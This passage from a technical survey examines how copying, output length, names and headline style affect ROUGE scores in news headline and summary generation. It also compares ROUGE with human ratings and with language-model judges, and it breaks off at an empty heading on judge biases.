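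The largest effect of copying on headlines is in Russian. Gusev (2019), in *Importance of Copying Mechanism for News Headline Generation*, entered a contest to generate headlines from full articles, with a hidden test set. His scores are the mean of the F1 scores for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. His best network with a copying mechanism scored 23.00 on the hidden set, and his best without one scored 15.40. The first network had 43 million parameters and the second 25 million, so copying may not account for the whole gap.

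A fairer comparison uses two networks of 25 million parameters that differ only in the copying mechanism. Gusev trained both on articles that the news agency RIA Novosti published from 2010 to 2014. He tested them on other RIA Novosti articles and on articles that another outlet, Lenta.ru, published from 1999 to 2018.

| Test articles | Without copying | With copying | First sentence of the article |
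|---|---|---|---|
| RIA Novosti | 30.31 | 33.81 | 17.12 |
| Lenta.ru | 13.91 | 22.53 | 18.59 |

Copying added 3.5 points on articles like those in training and 8.6 on articles from Lenta.ru, where the network without copying scored below the first sentence. New names probably explain part of the larger gain. The Lenta.ru articles cover many years outside the training period, so they mention people and places that seldom or never appear in the training articles. The two outlets also differ in style, and RIA Novosti's first sentences score lower as headlines because they contain the place, the date and the author's name.

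Networks that build words from fragments can spell names they have never seen, which should reduce the need to copy. On RIA Novosti articles, a fragment-based network with 25 million parameters and no copying scored 33.58, and one with 10 million parameters and copying scored 33.57. On Lenta.ru, the smaller network scored 20.32 and the larger one 15.89, so spelling out names did not make up for the lack of copying there.

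Even names can vary in Russian, because their endings change with grammatical case. One of Gusev's articles reports the death of the journalist Mark Deutch. The reference headline quotes his widow and has his name in the genitive, "marka deycha". Gusev's largest network produced a headline about his drowning on the island of Bali, with the name in the nominative, "mark deych". Both forms are correct, but neither word of the name matches.

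### ROUGE without the names

Computing ROUGE without counting matches on names would show how much of a score depends on them. Chen, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2021) did this for a different task in *Controlled Neural Sentence-Level Reframing of News Articles*. Their networks read the sentences before and after a gap in a news article and wrote the missing one, with an emphasis such as economics or crime. One network received only the neighbouring sentences, while another also received the names from the original sentence, which was the reference.

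| Network | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-1 without name matches |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring sentences only | 16.37 | 13.51 |
| Neighbouring sentences and the reference's names | 27.06 | 14.91 |

Adding the names raised the ordinary score by 10.69 points but the score without name matches by only 1.40, so nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from repeating the names. About a sixth of the first network's score also came from names, although it had not been given them. Chen and colleagues did not report ROUGE-2 without names, because removing names disturbs the word pairs around them and makes the score unreliable.

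These percentages don't carry over to headlines, because a missing sentence is harder to predict than a headline, so the networks had few other matches. Nobody seems to have computed ROUGE without name matches for a lead or full-text baseline on Gigaword or DUC-2004, though programs that find names in text are freely available.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure what share of ROUGE matches comes from names either. The closest figures are in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020), which sorts the single-word matches behind ROUGE-1 into types. A match can belong to more than one type. The summaries came from a 2008 NIST evaluation, where each one covers about ten news articles, and from two neural networks summarising CNN/Daily Mail articles.

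| Type of word | Share of matches, 2008 summaries | Share of matches, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | 54.6% | 48.4% |
| Common nouns | 17.9% | 31.8% |
| Proper nouns | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| Named entities | 13.5% | 0.1% |
| Verbs | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Numerals | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The tiny shares for names on CNN/Daily Mail are an artefact of lower-case text. Deutsch and Roth explain that the networks' summaries had no capital letters, which the software that labels words relies on to spot names. It seems to have labelled most of the names as common nouns, since names and common nouns together make up about 32 per cent of the matches on CNN/Daily Mail and 33 per cent in the 2008 summaries.

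In the 2008 summaries, one match in seven is a proper noun. More than half are stop words, which headline writers often leave out, and about a third of the rest are proper nouns. Proper nouns therefore probably make up more than 15 per cent of matches in headlines, but how much more depends on the data.

Recent work tends to score names separately instead of removing them from ROUGE. *CHI* (2026), a measure of invented content in summaries, extracts the names from the source, the reference and the summary and compares the three sets. If the reference uses only some of the source's names, copying all of them generally lowers the CHI score for names, so a baseline that copies the full text would do worse than a summary with only the reference's names. *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models* (2026) scores captions for news videos partly by the names they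 recover, and accepts "Boric" and "Gabriel Boric" as the same person.

The credit a copied name receives depends on the matching rule. If a headline has "castro" and a copy has "fidel castro", ROUGE-1 counts one matched word and one unmatched word. The video benchmark's rule would accept the whole name. *CHI* expands acronyms but otherwise compares complete names, so it would apparently treat the two as different people.

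## What trained systems gain beyond copying

Supervised systems beat a copied opening by 6 to 18 ROUGE-1 points on Gigaword. Some of that margin may come from better summarising, and the rest from picking better words to copy, writing to a better length or sounding more like a headline. In 2015 Rush and colleagues ran two tests that begin to separate these explanations. One encouraged their network to copy more, and the other allowed it only to copy.

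### Tuning a network to copy more

Rush and colleagues' first network, ABS, often failed to carry over words that it should have taken straight from the sentence, such as names it had never met in training. ABS+ is the same network with a different rule for choosing the next word. ABS ranks candidates by the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each one. ABS+ adds four terms to that number:

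- one if the word occurs in the input
- one if the word and the one before it occur side by side in the input
- one if the last three words do
- one if the word comes earlier in the input than the word before it, which marks a change of order

Rush and colleagues set each term's weight by searching for the values that gave the highest ROUGE on DUC-2003, the previous year's contest data.

Tuning ABS for a higher ROUGE score made it copy more. On Gigaword, the share of output words that also occur in the input rose from 85.4 per cent to 91.5 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent in human headlines. Every ROUGE score rose too, but ROUGE-1 gained 1.63 points on DUC-2004 and only 0.12 on Gigaword, perhaps because the DUC-2004 references are more like the tuning data. Rush and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards input words "is useful for the underlying metric".

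The same thing happens with much newer models. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) makes a similar change to three open language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, without further training. At each step, the method finds every token (a word or part of a word) that follows the token the model has just written somewhere in the article. It adds a constant to the model's score for each of those tokens, which makes the model more likely to continue with a word pair from the article.

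They tested this on CNN/Daily Mail and three other collections. With Llama 3.1 on CNN/Daily Mail, the share of steps at which the last token also occurred in the article rose from 85.9 to 91.2 per cent, almost the same change as in 2015. Llama's ROUGE-2 score rose from 16.99 to 18.12, but its ROUGE-1 score rose by only 0.19. It also recovered only 2 per cent of the reference words missing from the article, down from 4. The other two models gained 2.0 and 2.7 points on ROUGE-2, though one of them lost 0.3 on ROUGE-1.

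More copying may still make summaries more accurate. Raters compared 50 pairs of Llama summaries, written with and without the change, for faithfulness to the article. They preferred the new summary in nine cases and the old one in four, and called the rest ties. Iyer and Caragea call this a significant improvement, but a nine-to-four split could easily arise by chance.

The comparison of the three models has no lead baseline. The improved Llama has the best ROUGE scores of the three, with 40.35 on ROUGE-1, 18.12 on ROUGE-2 and 36.71 on ROUGE-L. These are only about the same as the 40.34, 17.70 and 36.57 that See and colleagues reported in 2017 for Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences.

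### A network that may only copy

In their second test, Rush and colleagues restricted ABS+ to words from the input. It could still reorder or repeat them, so it was extractive but not a compression system. The table gives recall on DUC-2003. The version marked "Greedy" picks the best next word at each step, while the others use beam search, which keeps several partial headlines and chooses among them at the end.

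| Version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words network, any word | 22.15 | 4.60 | 18.23 |
| ABS+, any word, greedy | 26.67 | 6.72 | 21.70 |
| ABS+, input words only | 27.89 | 7.56 | 22.84 |
| ABS+, any word | 28.48 | 8.91 | 23.97 |

When ABS+ was not allowed to use new words, its ROUGE-1 score fell by 0.59 points, about 2 per cent, and its ROUGE-2 score fell by 1.35 points, about 15 per cent. The larger loss on word pairs makes sense because a headline often joins two copied words with a small word or a verb form that the source sentence lacks.

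How the network weights the input words matters far more. The bag-of-words version weights them all equally at every step, while ABS+ uses attention to recalculate the weights for each new headline word. The gap between the two is 6.33 points, though part of it may come from the tuning towards copied words, which the bag-of-words version does not seem to have had.

Rush and colleagues also tuned the weights on DUC-2003, so all the ABS+ scores are somewhat inflated. They don't mention tuning separate weights for the extractive version, and doing so might have narrowed its gap.

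Later results on DUC-2004 also suggest that new words add little to ROUGE scores there. One version of Schumann and colleagues' program, which only picks words from the sentence, learned fluency from headlines and word meanings from tweets. It was trained without any sentences paired with their headlines, yet it scores 27.41 on ROUGE-1 and 8.76 on ROUGE-2. ABS+, which was trained on about four million such pairs, scores 28.18 and 8.49.

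### People scored against one another

DUC-2004 has four human summaries of each article, so Rush and colleagues could score people the same way as systems. Scored against one another, the human summaries average 29.21 on ROUGE-1, 8.38 on ROUGE-2 and 24.46 on ROUGE-L. The best of the eight human summarisers reaches 31.7 on ROUGE-1. ABS+ is one point below the human average on ROUGE-1 and slightly above it on ROUGE-2, but Rush and colleagues still call their model "far from human performance".

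The human score measures how often people choose the same words, and a system can match it without writing as well as they do. Suppose 60 per cent of people would build a summary around one fact and 40 per cent around another, and both make good summaries. Two people picked at random choose the same fact 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A program that always chooses the more popular fact agrees with a random person 60 per cent of the time, so it beats the average human score.

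A program can also get the facts wrong without losing much on ROUGE. In one of Rush and colleagues' Gigaword examples, the White House warns Iran of possible new sanctions, and the reference headline is "us warns iran of step backward on nuclear issue". ABS wrote "iran warns of possible new sanctions on nuclear work", which makes Iran the country giving the warning. This headline shares five of its nine words with the reference, for a ROUGE-1 F1 of 10/18, or 0.56. An accurate headline such as "white house threatens iran with new sanctions" shares only "iran" and scores 2/16, or 0.13.

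The comparison is uneven in two other ways. The assessors had the full article, while the system had only its first sentence. A person's summary can be scored against only the other three references, while a system's summary can be scored against all four, which gives systems a small advantage if the scoring software keeps the best match.

The 2025 length-control system scores 30.11, above the human average. The highest DUC-2004 score on the NLP-progress list, 32.57, is above the best human summariser's.

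A far more capable model can also score no higher on ROUGE-1 than ABS+, the 2015 network. In *InstructCMP*, Do, Kwon and colleagues (2024) told Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to shorten each DUC-2004 sentence to about 11 words. Without training on headlines, it scored 28.14 on ROUGE-1, against 28.18 for ABS+, and 9.43 on ROUGE-2, against 8.49. Its outputs averaged 10.6 words when the length limit allows about 13. Shorter outputs lower recall, so the near-equal ROUGE-1 scores understate how well it did.

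### Supervised scores on Gigaword since 2015

Gigaword has no human score to compare with, because each sentence has only one headline, but it has a longer record of supervised results. Most of the figures below come from the comparison in *A New Approach to Overgenerating and Scoring Abstractive Summaries* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The 2015 score is the F1 figure on the NLP-progress list.

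| Year | System | Main idea | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | ABS+ | attention, tuned towards copying | 29.76 | – |
| 2016 | Nallapati and colleagues | recurrent network | 32.67 | 15.59 |
| 2017 | SEASS | filters the sentence before writing | 36.15 | 17.54 |
| 2018 | R3Sum | rewrites a retrieved headline | 37.04 | 19.03 |
| 2019 | MASS | pre-training on general text | 38.73 | 19.71 |
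| 2019 | UniLM | pre-training on general text | 38.90 | 20.05 |
| 2019 | PEGASUS | pre-training on missing sentences | 39.12 | 19.86 |
| 2021 | Song and colleagues | chooses a length for each headline | 39.27 | 20.40 |

ROUGE-1 rose by 9.5 points in six years, and two-thirds of the rise came in the first two years. The four systems from 2019 to 2021 are within 0.54 points of one another. NLP-progress lists one slightly higher score, 39.51 for ProphetNet in 2020.

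*PEGASUS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) shows that the later gains came from pre-training and from larger networks trained on more text. The researchers removed important sentences from web pages and news articles, trained a network to write them back from the remaining text, and then trained it further on Gigaword. A network of 223 million parameters scored 35.70 without this pre-training, slightly below SEASS, and 36.91 with it. A network of 568 million parameters, pre-trained on far more text, reached 39.12.

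Part of that last step may not be due to size. Zhang and colleagues adjusted a length penalty for the large network on each data set, which affects how long its outputs are. They also used beam search for the large network, and apparently not for the smaller ones.

Work since 2021 hasn't obviously raised the best score on Gigaword. The 2025 length-control system scores 36.74, below the pre-trained systems of 2019. Other recent studies use different data. Do and colleagues tested on DUC-2004 and three sets of shortened sentences, while Iyer and Caragea used longer news summaries and scientific papers.

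### The extractive ceiling

Schumann and colleagues' extractive ceiling of 45 ROUGE-1 points on Gigaword, which comes from the 45 per cent of headline words that also occur in the sentence, rises to 62 if the output has only those words. For any shared fraction s, such an output scores

F1 = 2s / (1 + s)

The figure of 62 is a little too high as an average over the test set, because headlines differ in how many of their words also appear in the sentence. Each extra shared word adds less to F1 than the one before, so a mixture of high and low shares gives a lower average F1 than a uniform share of 45 per cent. If a fifth of the headlines shared no words with their sentences, as the scores of copied openings suggest, and the rest shared 56 per cent, the average F1 would be 0.8 × 72, or 58.

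The best supervised systems score about 39, below both ceilings, so their scores don't show that they write anything a perfect copier couldn't match. A score of 50 wouldn't show that either. A real copier has to select words without access to the editor's choices, and much of the remaining gap comes from selecting the wrong ones. Song and colleagues' network wrote ten versions of each headline. When they picked the version closest to the reference, ROUGE-2 was 33.4, compared with 20.4 when a program picked without using the reference.

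Dividing a system's recall by the same 45 per cent gives a rough measure of how well it chooses content. ABS+ has a recall of 31.00, so its outputs of about eight words contained at most about two-thirds of the words that the headline and sentence share. The prefix baseline, with a recall of 23.14, contained half of them in about 13 words. A system that scores 39 with outputs as long as the headline might have included 87 per cent of the shared words, or it might have included two-thirds and produced the other matches from patterns it learned from headlines in training. ROUGE doesn't distinguish the two, and Song and colleagues' comparison reports no other measure.

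### Content, style, length and names

Schumann and colleagues' program makes some of these easier to separate, because its scoring formula has separate parts for fluency and closeness in meaning. At ten words, replacing only the headlines behind the meaning part with tweets raised ROUGE-1 from 27.52 to 28.26, and replacing them with a large general news corpus raised it to 28.80. Better choice of content is the most likely reason, although the news corpus contains full articles and might have taught the program something about which words belong together in the news.

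Training on headlines instead of news sentences adds about 3 ROUGE points on Gigaword at summary lengths of eight or ten words, and 1.83 points on DUC-2004, where the references are not headlines. For the container-ship sentence, the version trained on sentences returns the ten-word summary "a container ship ran aground but there were no casualties". The version trained on headlines returns "container ship ran aground at french port but no casualties". Headline style drops "a", "there" and "were", which makes room for "at french port". The content words "french" and "port" match the reference and raise F1 from 6/17 (0.35) to 10/17 (0.59).

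Length has the largest measured effect of the four. Song and colleagues built a network that can write a headline of any length by filling in a fixed number of blanks, starting with the word it predicts with the most confidence. Lengths here are in tokens and include the full stop.

| Tokens in each headline | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32.01 | 13.47 |
| 8 | 35.42 | 15.68 |
| 9 | 37.05 | 17.39 |
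| 11 | 38.05 | 18.24 |
| 13 | 37.27 | 17.85 |
| 16 | 35.13 | 16.00 |
| Chosen for each sentence | 39.27 | 20.40 |

The same network with the same training would rank below the 2016 system if its outputs were seven tokens long and above the 2018 system if they were eleven. The best fixed length is close to the references' median of 12 tokens, and well below the roughly 18 words at which a plain copy scores best.

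Choosing a length for each sentence adds another 1.22 points. Song and colleagues' program takes the length of the summary that an ordinary summariser would have written for that sentence and favours versions close to it. This is a skill, since some stories need longer headlines than others, but it is different from finding the main point.

Better copying of names seems to matter less on Gigaword than on data with unfamiliar names. On Gigaword, Zhou and colleagues' copying network gained at most 0.75 points on any measure, while Gusev's gained 8.6 on articles from a Russian news outlet absent from its training data.

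These amounts can't be added up to explain the 18-point gap between a copied opening and the best systems, because they come from different programs and a gain in one often depends on another, as the French port shows.

### What a paper needs to report

Readers can interpret a gain over earlier systems only if the paper includes a few more numbers, most of which cost little to produce.

- **Lead baselines at the system's own length.** The usual eight-word copy is too weak an opponent for a system that writes 15 words. On DUC-2004 the 75-character prefix serves the purpose only if the system fills the space.
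- **Output length.** An average length is the minimum. A system that can write to order should have scores at several lengths, as Song and colleagues' does, because a single score may reflect a lucky choice.
- **The copied share.** This needs the references' own share beside it, which is about 45 per cent on Gigaword. Iyer and Caragea also counted how many of the words missing from the source a system got right. On Gigaword, that count would show whether a score of 39 comes from better copying or from writing.
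- **Confidence intervals.** Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported gain on CNN/Daily Mail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. They estimated the uncertainty of a score by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and rescoring it, a thousand times over. See and colleagues' margin of error on CNN/Daily Mail was about 0.25 points with 11,490 articles. Gigaword has 1,951 test pairs, so if its scores vary as much from item to item, the margin is about 0.6, which is more than the whole spread of the top four systems in the table. Bootstrapping the difference between two systems on the same sentences gives a narrower and more useful interval, but it requires the outputs of both.
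- **The test sample and the ROUGE settings.** Zhang and colleagues list UniLM at 38.45 on Gigaword, and Song and colleagues list it at 38.90. Nallapati and colleagues' network appears as 34.97 in Fevry and Phang's comparison and as 32.67 in Song and colleagues', probably because the test pairs differ. Song and colleagues also scored their own system on the original text, with its numbers and rare words intact, so its lead of 0.15 over PEGASUS means little. Even within one paper, similar figures can measure different things. Do and colleagues give Llama 2 a ROUGE-1 of 28.19 on DUC-2004 with 13 billion parameters and 28.14 with 70 billion, but the first is F1 on complete outputs and the second is recall after a cut at 75 characters.

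## Whether higher ROUGE scores match human judgement

A one-point advantage in ROUGE matters only if readers can see a difference between the summaries. Several research groups have asked people to grade or compare summaries they had scored with ROUGE, but few groups included a copied opening among those summaries.

### Grades for grammar and meaning

Fevry and Phang asked six native English speakers to grade summaries from 1 to 5. For grammar, the raters saw only the summary. For meaning, they also saw the original sentence and judged how much of its information the summary kept. The summaries came from three versions of the unsupervised network, the supervised network and the real headlines. Each rater graded ten summaries from each of these five sources on each question, without being told which systems were involved. This gave 60 grades per source on each question.

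| Source of the summary | ROUGE-1 | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised, trained on shuffled word pairs | 27.72 | 3.53 | 2.53 |
| Unsupervised, shuffled single words, with embedding | 28.12 | 2.82 | 2.50 |
| Unsupervised, shuffled word pairs, with embedding | 28.42 | 2.87 | 2.13 |
| Supervised | 35.50 | 3.43 | 2.60 |
| Real headline | – | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Adding the sentence embedding to the network trained on word pairs raised ROUGE-1 by 0.70 points, but it cut the grammar grade from 3.53 to 2.87 and the meaning grade from 2.53 to 2.13. The standard errors are between 0.13 and 0.18, so the fall in grammar is too large to be due to chance and the fall in meaning is borderline. On meaning, the raters ranked the three unsupervised versions in the opposite order to ROUGE-1, although two of them are only 0.03 apart.

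The supervised network scored almost eight ROUGE-1 points higher than the best-graded unsupervised one, but raters graded the two about the same, with the supervised network 0.10 lower on grammar and 0.07 higher on meaning. With 60 grades each, the comparison could have missed a real difference of up to half a point. It may also have disadvantaged the supervised network, because Fevry and Phang had it generate summaries of about 15 words, nearly twice the length of the headlines it was trained on.

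Part of the ROUGE gap comes from headline style, which the supervised network had learned and which neither question asked the raters about.

In one test pair, the real headline is "chirac arrives in romania". Two of the unsupervised outputs begin "french president jacques chirac arrived here friday". The first continues "to hold talks with romanian leaders on nato" and the second "at the start of talks to join nato". Each has 15 words and matches two of the headline's four, "chirac" and, with stemming, "arrived", so each scores 4/19, or 0.21. Fevry and Phang consider both outputs good summaries and their ROUGE scores too low. The second output doesn't mention Romania, but it gets the same score as the first.

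Fevry and Phang did not show the raters either copying baseline. On another test sentence, copying the first eight words gives "wall street stocks rallied friday as a weak". The headline is "wall street shrugs off weak gdp pushes higher", so the copy scores 6/16, or 0.38. The unsupervised network's output, which wrongly attributes the rally to "upbeat economic news", scores 0.17. A rater would probably mark the copy down for stopping mid-phrase.

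The whole sentence would have done far better with the raters. It is grammatical and loses no information, so it should score close to 5 on both questions, higher than the real headlines did. Neither question is about length, so this human test has the same loophole as ROUGE recall without a length limit.

### Choosing between two headlines

Schumann and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing headlines of similar length. For each of 100 Gigaword sentences, five annotators saw the sentence and two headlines in random order. They chose which headline was more faithful to the sentence and which was more fluent, or called a tie, and the majority decided. One headline came from Schumann and colleagues' own ten-word system, trained on headlines, and the other came from either Wang and Lee's network or Zhou and Rush's system.

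| Compared with | Lead on ROUGE-1 | Fidelity: won, tied, lost | Fluency: won, tied, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lee | 0.23 | 44, 30, 26 | 45, 40, 15 |
| Zhou and Rush | 1.04 | 35, 35, 30 | 24, 49, 27 |

The annotators clearly preferred Schumann and colleagues' headlines to Wang and Lee's, even though Schumann and colleagues' ROUGE-1 lead was small enough to be noise. They saw no real difference between Schumann and colleagues' headlines and Zhou and Rush's, although the ROUGE-1 lead over Zhou and Rush was more than four times as large.

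The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.25 for the comparison with Wang and Lee and 0.17 for Zhou and Rush. Such disagreement tends to hide real differences, so the draw with Zhou and Rush is weak evidence that the two systems are equally good. Disagreement is much less likely to produce a result as lopsided as 45 wins to 15. Schumann and colleagues didn't include a copied opening in the comparison.

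### Ratings of copied openings

Sun and colleagues did include one in a pilot study on longer summaries. They took 60 articles from Newsroom, a collection of 1.3 million news summaries, and had crowd workers rate six systems' summaries of them from 1 to 7. The informativeness rating measured how well a summary captured the article's key points.

| System | Average length | Informativeness | Informativeness, adjusted for length |
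|---|---|---|---|
| "Fragments" | 31 | 2.96 | 0.75 |
| Pointer-generator trained on Newsroom, version 1 | 42 | 3.10 | 0.73 |
| TextRank | 49 | 3.16 | 0.71 |
| Pointer-generator trained on Newsroom, version 2 | 68 | 3.28 | 0.68 |
| Pointer-generator trained on CNN/Daily Mail | 71 | 3.22 | 0.66 |
| Lead-3 | 79 | 3.36 | 0.67 |

Lead-3 ranked first for informativeness and as a substitute for reading the article. Its summaries were also the longest, and the correlation between informativeness and length was 0.96. The "fragments" system represents the best result an extractive system can achieve, presumably measured by overlap with the reference. It had the shortest summaries and the lowest informativeness.

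To test the effect of length alone, Sun and colleagues showed workers copied openings of up to 50, 70, 90 and 110 words, each next to the reference summary. They told the workers to assume that the reference covered all the key points. Average informativeness ratings rose with length, from 4.13 to 4.55, 4.94 and 5.22, while wordiness ratings changed little and followed no clear pattern. ROUGE F1 also rises over this range, so reporting both ROUGE F1 and informativeness may count the same advantage twice.

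Sun and colleagues then divided each system's rating by the rating of a copied opening of the same length. The last column of the table shows the results, with Lead-3 falling from first place to fifth. This adjustment is doubtful because Lead-3 is itself a copied opening, so its adjusted rating should be about 1, but it is 0.67. The workers rated such openings about 5.0 when they compared them with a reference but only 3.36 in the original task, so the division mixes two scales.

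Huang, Cui and colleagues, in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, had annotators mark errors in ten systems' summaries of 150 CNN/Daily Mail articles instead of grading them. The annotator selected each faulty stretch of text and named the type of error and the part of the sentence it affected. Errors were classed as minor, major or critical using a fixed table, with deductions in the ratio 1 to 5 to 10. The final score, out of 100, depends on the total deduction per word of summary. On 20 documents, different annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.86, so this method left less room for personal taste than choosing between headlines did.

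BART and the two BertSum systems in the table were pre-trained on general text. BertSumExt picks whole sentences from the article, while BertSumExtAbs and BART write their own.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Score from errors | Unneeded content | Omissions | Misstated or invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 43.28 | 89.37 | 135 | 115 | 2 |
| BertSumExt | 42.69 | 86.03 | 160 | 185 | 0 |
| SummaRuNNer | 41.11 | 85.43 | 156 | 193 | 0 |
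| Lead-3 | 41.63 | 81.96 | 329 | 196 | 0 |
| BertSumExtAbs | 41.87 | 81.52 | 165 | 213 | 7 |
| Pointer-generator with repetition control | 39.90 | 77.80 | 143 | 256 | 16 |
| TextRank | 33.81 | 77.07 | 272 | 309 | 0 |
| Pointer-generator | 38.89 | 72.55 | 117 | 286 | 14 |
| Bottom-up | 41.19 | 67.99 | 207 | 287 | 72 |
| Network without copying | 31.87 | 36.61 | 125 | 329 | 346 |

Lead-3 ranks fourth out of ten systems on both measures. It includes more unneeded content than any other system, but it gets no facts wrong because it only copies. People who checked the summaries against the articles also ranked it above five of the neural systems, which suggests that its high score is not simply a fault of ROUGE.

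Length also helps Lead-3 here, because a longer summary can contain more errors for the same score. The error rates imply that Lead-3's summaries averaged about 66 words and the bottom-up system's about 46. Adding up the deductions without dividing by length puts Lead-3 sixth, behind BertSumExtAbs and the pointer-generator with repetition control.

### When ROUGE and people agree

The ten systems in Huang and colleagues' study form 45 pairs, and ROUGE-1 and the error scores put 37 of them in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.64). Four of the eight disagreements involve the bottom-up system, which matches many reference words but misstates facts.

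ROUGE-1 agrees with the annotators more often when the gap between two systems' scores is larger. In eight of the pairs, the systems are within one ROUGE-1 point of each other, and ROUGE-1 and the annotators disagree on the order of four of these pairs, which is no better than chance. They disagree on only four of the other 37 pairs. The typical half-point gain in papers on CNN/Daily Mail falls in the range where ROUGE did not predict the annotators' order. Eight pairs is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that ROUGE usually ranks a much better system above a much worse one.

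Supervised systems' lead of several points over unsupervised ones on Gigaword can be defended in the same way. It shows that the supervised systems write text more like real headlines, a quality Fevry and Phang's raters did not grade.

Across more systems, ROUGE correlates moderately at best with human judgement. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected expert and crowd ratings of 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The raters judged coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance (the choice of important content). Fabbri and colleagues compared the expert ratings with automatic measures, using 11 references per article. The figures below are Pearson correlations, seemingly calculated over individual summaries rather than system averages.

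| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Length of the summary | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Share of words copied from the article | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

A summary's word count predicts the experts' relevance ratings as well as ROUGE-L does, even when ROUGE-L uses 11 references to smooth out differences in wording. The share of copied words predicts consistency and fluency ratings much better than any version of ROUGE does. People who check a summary against its article therefore also reward copying, which is reasonable because copied sentences are rarely false or ungrammatical.

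Human ratings also depend on who the raters are. Fabbri and colleagues give an example with summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace. Experts gave a summary that reads well 5.0 for fluency and one containing the phrase "caught on camera camera camera" 1.7, while crowd workers gave them 3.4 and 2.8. Crowd ratings such as those in Sun and colleagues' pilot may therefore miss obvious faults.

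Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, tested 14 automatic measures against the SummEval ratings. They also had three open language models, of 7 to 32 billion parameters, rate the same summaries and took the majority vote. The table gives each measure's Kendall correlation with the human ratings, where accuracy is SummEval's consistency rating and coverage is its relevance rating.

| Measure | Accuracy | Coverage | Coherence | Fluency |
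|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Vote of three language models | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The highest correlation for any version of ROUGE on this data is 0.55, between ROUGE-L and accuracy. ROUGE's correlations with coverage, coherence and fluency are not statistically significant. Correlations of the same size would be significant across 1,600 individual summaries, so Nguyen and colleagues almost certainly used each system's average. With only 16 systems, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

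ROUGE agrees best with human ratings of accuracy, which is odd because it doesn't check facts. Copying is one likely reason, since it raises accuracy and usually raises ROUGE. A simpler explanation may be that Nguyen and colleagues computed ROUGE against the article itself, since they describe their focus as evaluation without references. In that case any copied text would score well, and the 0.55 would be weak evidence for ROUGE as papers normally use it.

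The correlation also depends on the data. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy for one system's summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, but −0.02 for another system's summaries of XSum articles, where the reference summaries reword the articles more.

Nguyen and colleagues report that, on a set of 30 patents, three models scored high on ROUGE by copying long phrases or whole sentences, but raters gave them low grades for clarity. Across all the models they tested on patents, ROUGE and clarity still had a positive correlation of 0.40 to 0.60, but with so few models it was not statistically significant.

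### Which measures papers use

The use of ROUGE has hardly declined. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers presented at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed the 3,334 that dealt with generating text. About 95 per cent of these used automatic measures. In the papers on summarisation, which make up 22 per cent of the set, ROUGE and BERTScore are still the dominant measures.

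The share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 per cent over the period. The share that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1 per cent before 2023 to 46 per cent in 2025, when it passed human evaluation for the first time. These counts are fairly reliable, since people checking a sample of 110 papers agreed with 95 per cent of the extracted answers about language-model judges and 90 per cent of those about human evaluation.

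Yang and colleagues also read 50 papers to see whether the researchers explained what their measures were for. Only about one in nine of the papers that used ROUGE named the quality it was supposed to measure, and the answers varied, including relevance, reuse of text, and grammar and redundancy. When a paper doesn't name the quality, readers can't tell whether a higher ROUGE score is meant to show better content or better writing.

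Of the 679 papers that used a language model as a judge, only 254 (37 per cent) compared its judgements with human ones. In the 70 comparisons that Yang and colleagues examined in detail, the typical correlation was fairly high for overall quality but about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. Nguyen and colleagues' three models reached a much higher correlation for fluency, 0.76, on SummEval.

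Nguyen and colleagues' own judges did much worse on long documents. For accuracy on scientific papers, their best combination of models correlated at 0.40 with the raters, compared with 0.70 for SummaC, an automatic measure built to detect factual inconsistency. For coverage of government reports, the combinations reached at most 0.02, while the best conventional measure reached 0.58.

### Summaries that readers prefer to the reference

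ROUGE gives its top score to a copy of the reference, so a summary better than the reference will usually lose points for differing from it. This mattered little when human headlines were clearly better than anything a program wrote, as Fevry and Phang's raters judged them to be.

Nguyen and colleagues, citing earlier studies, write that people strongly prefer summaries by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to those of older systems trained on news summaries, although GPT-3's ROUGE scores are significantly lower. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of news in which readers often preferred a language model's summary to the reference. On such data, a copied opening can score higher on ROUGE than a summary that readers would prefer.

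### Biases of language-model judges

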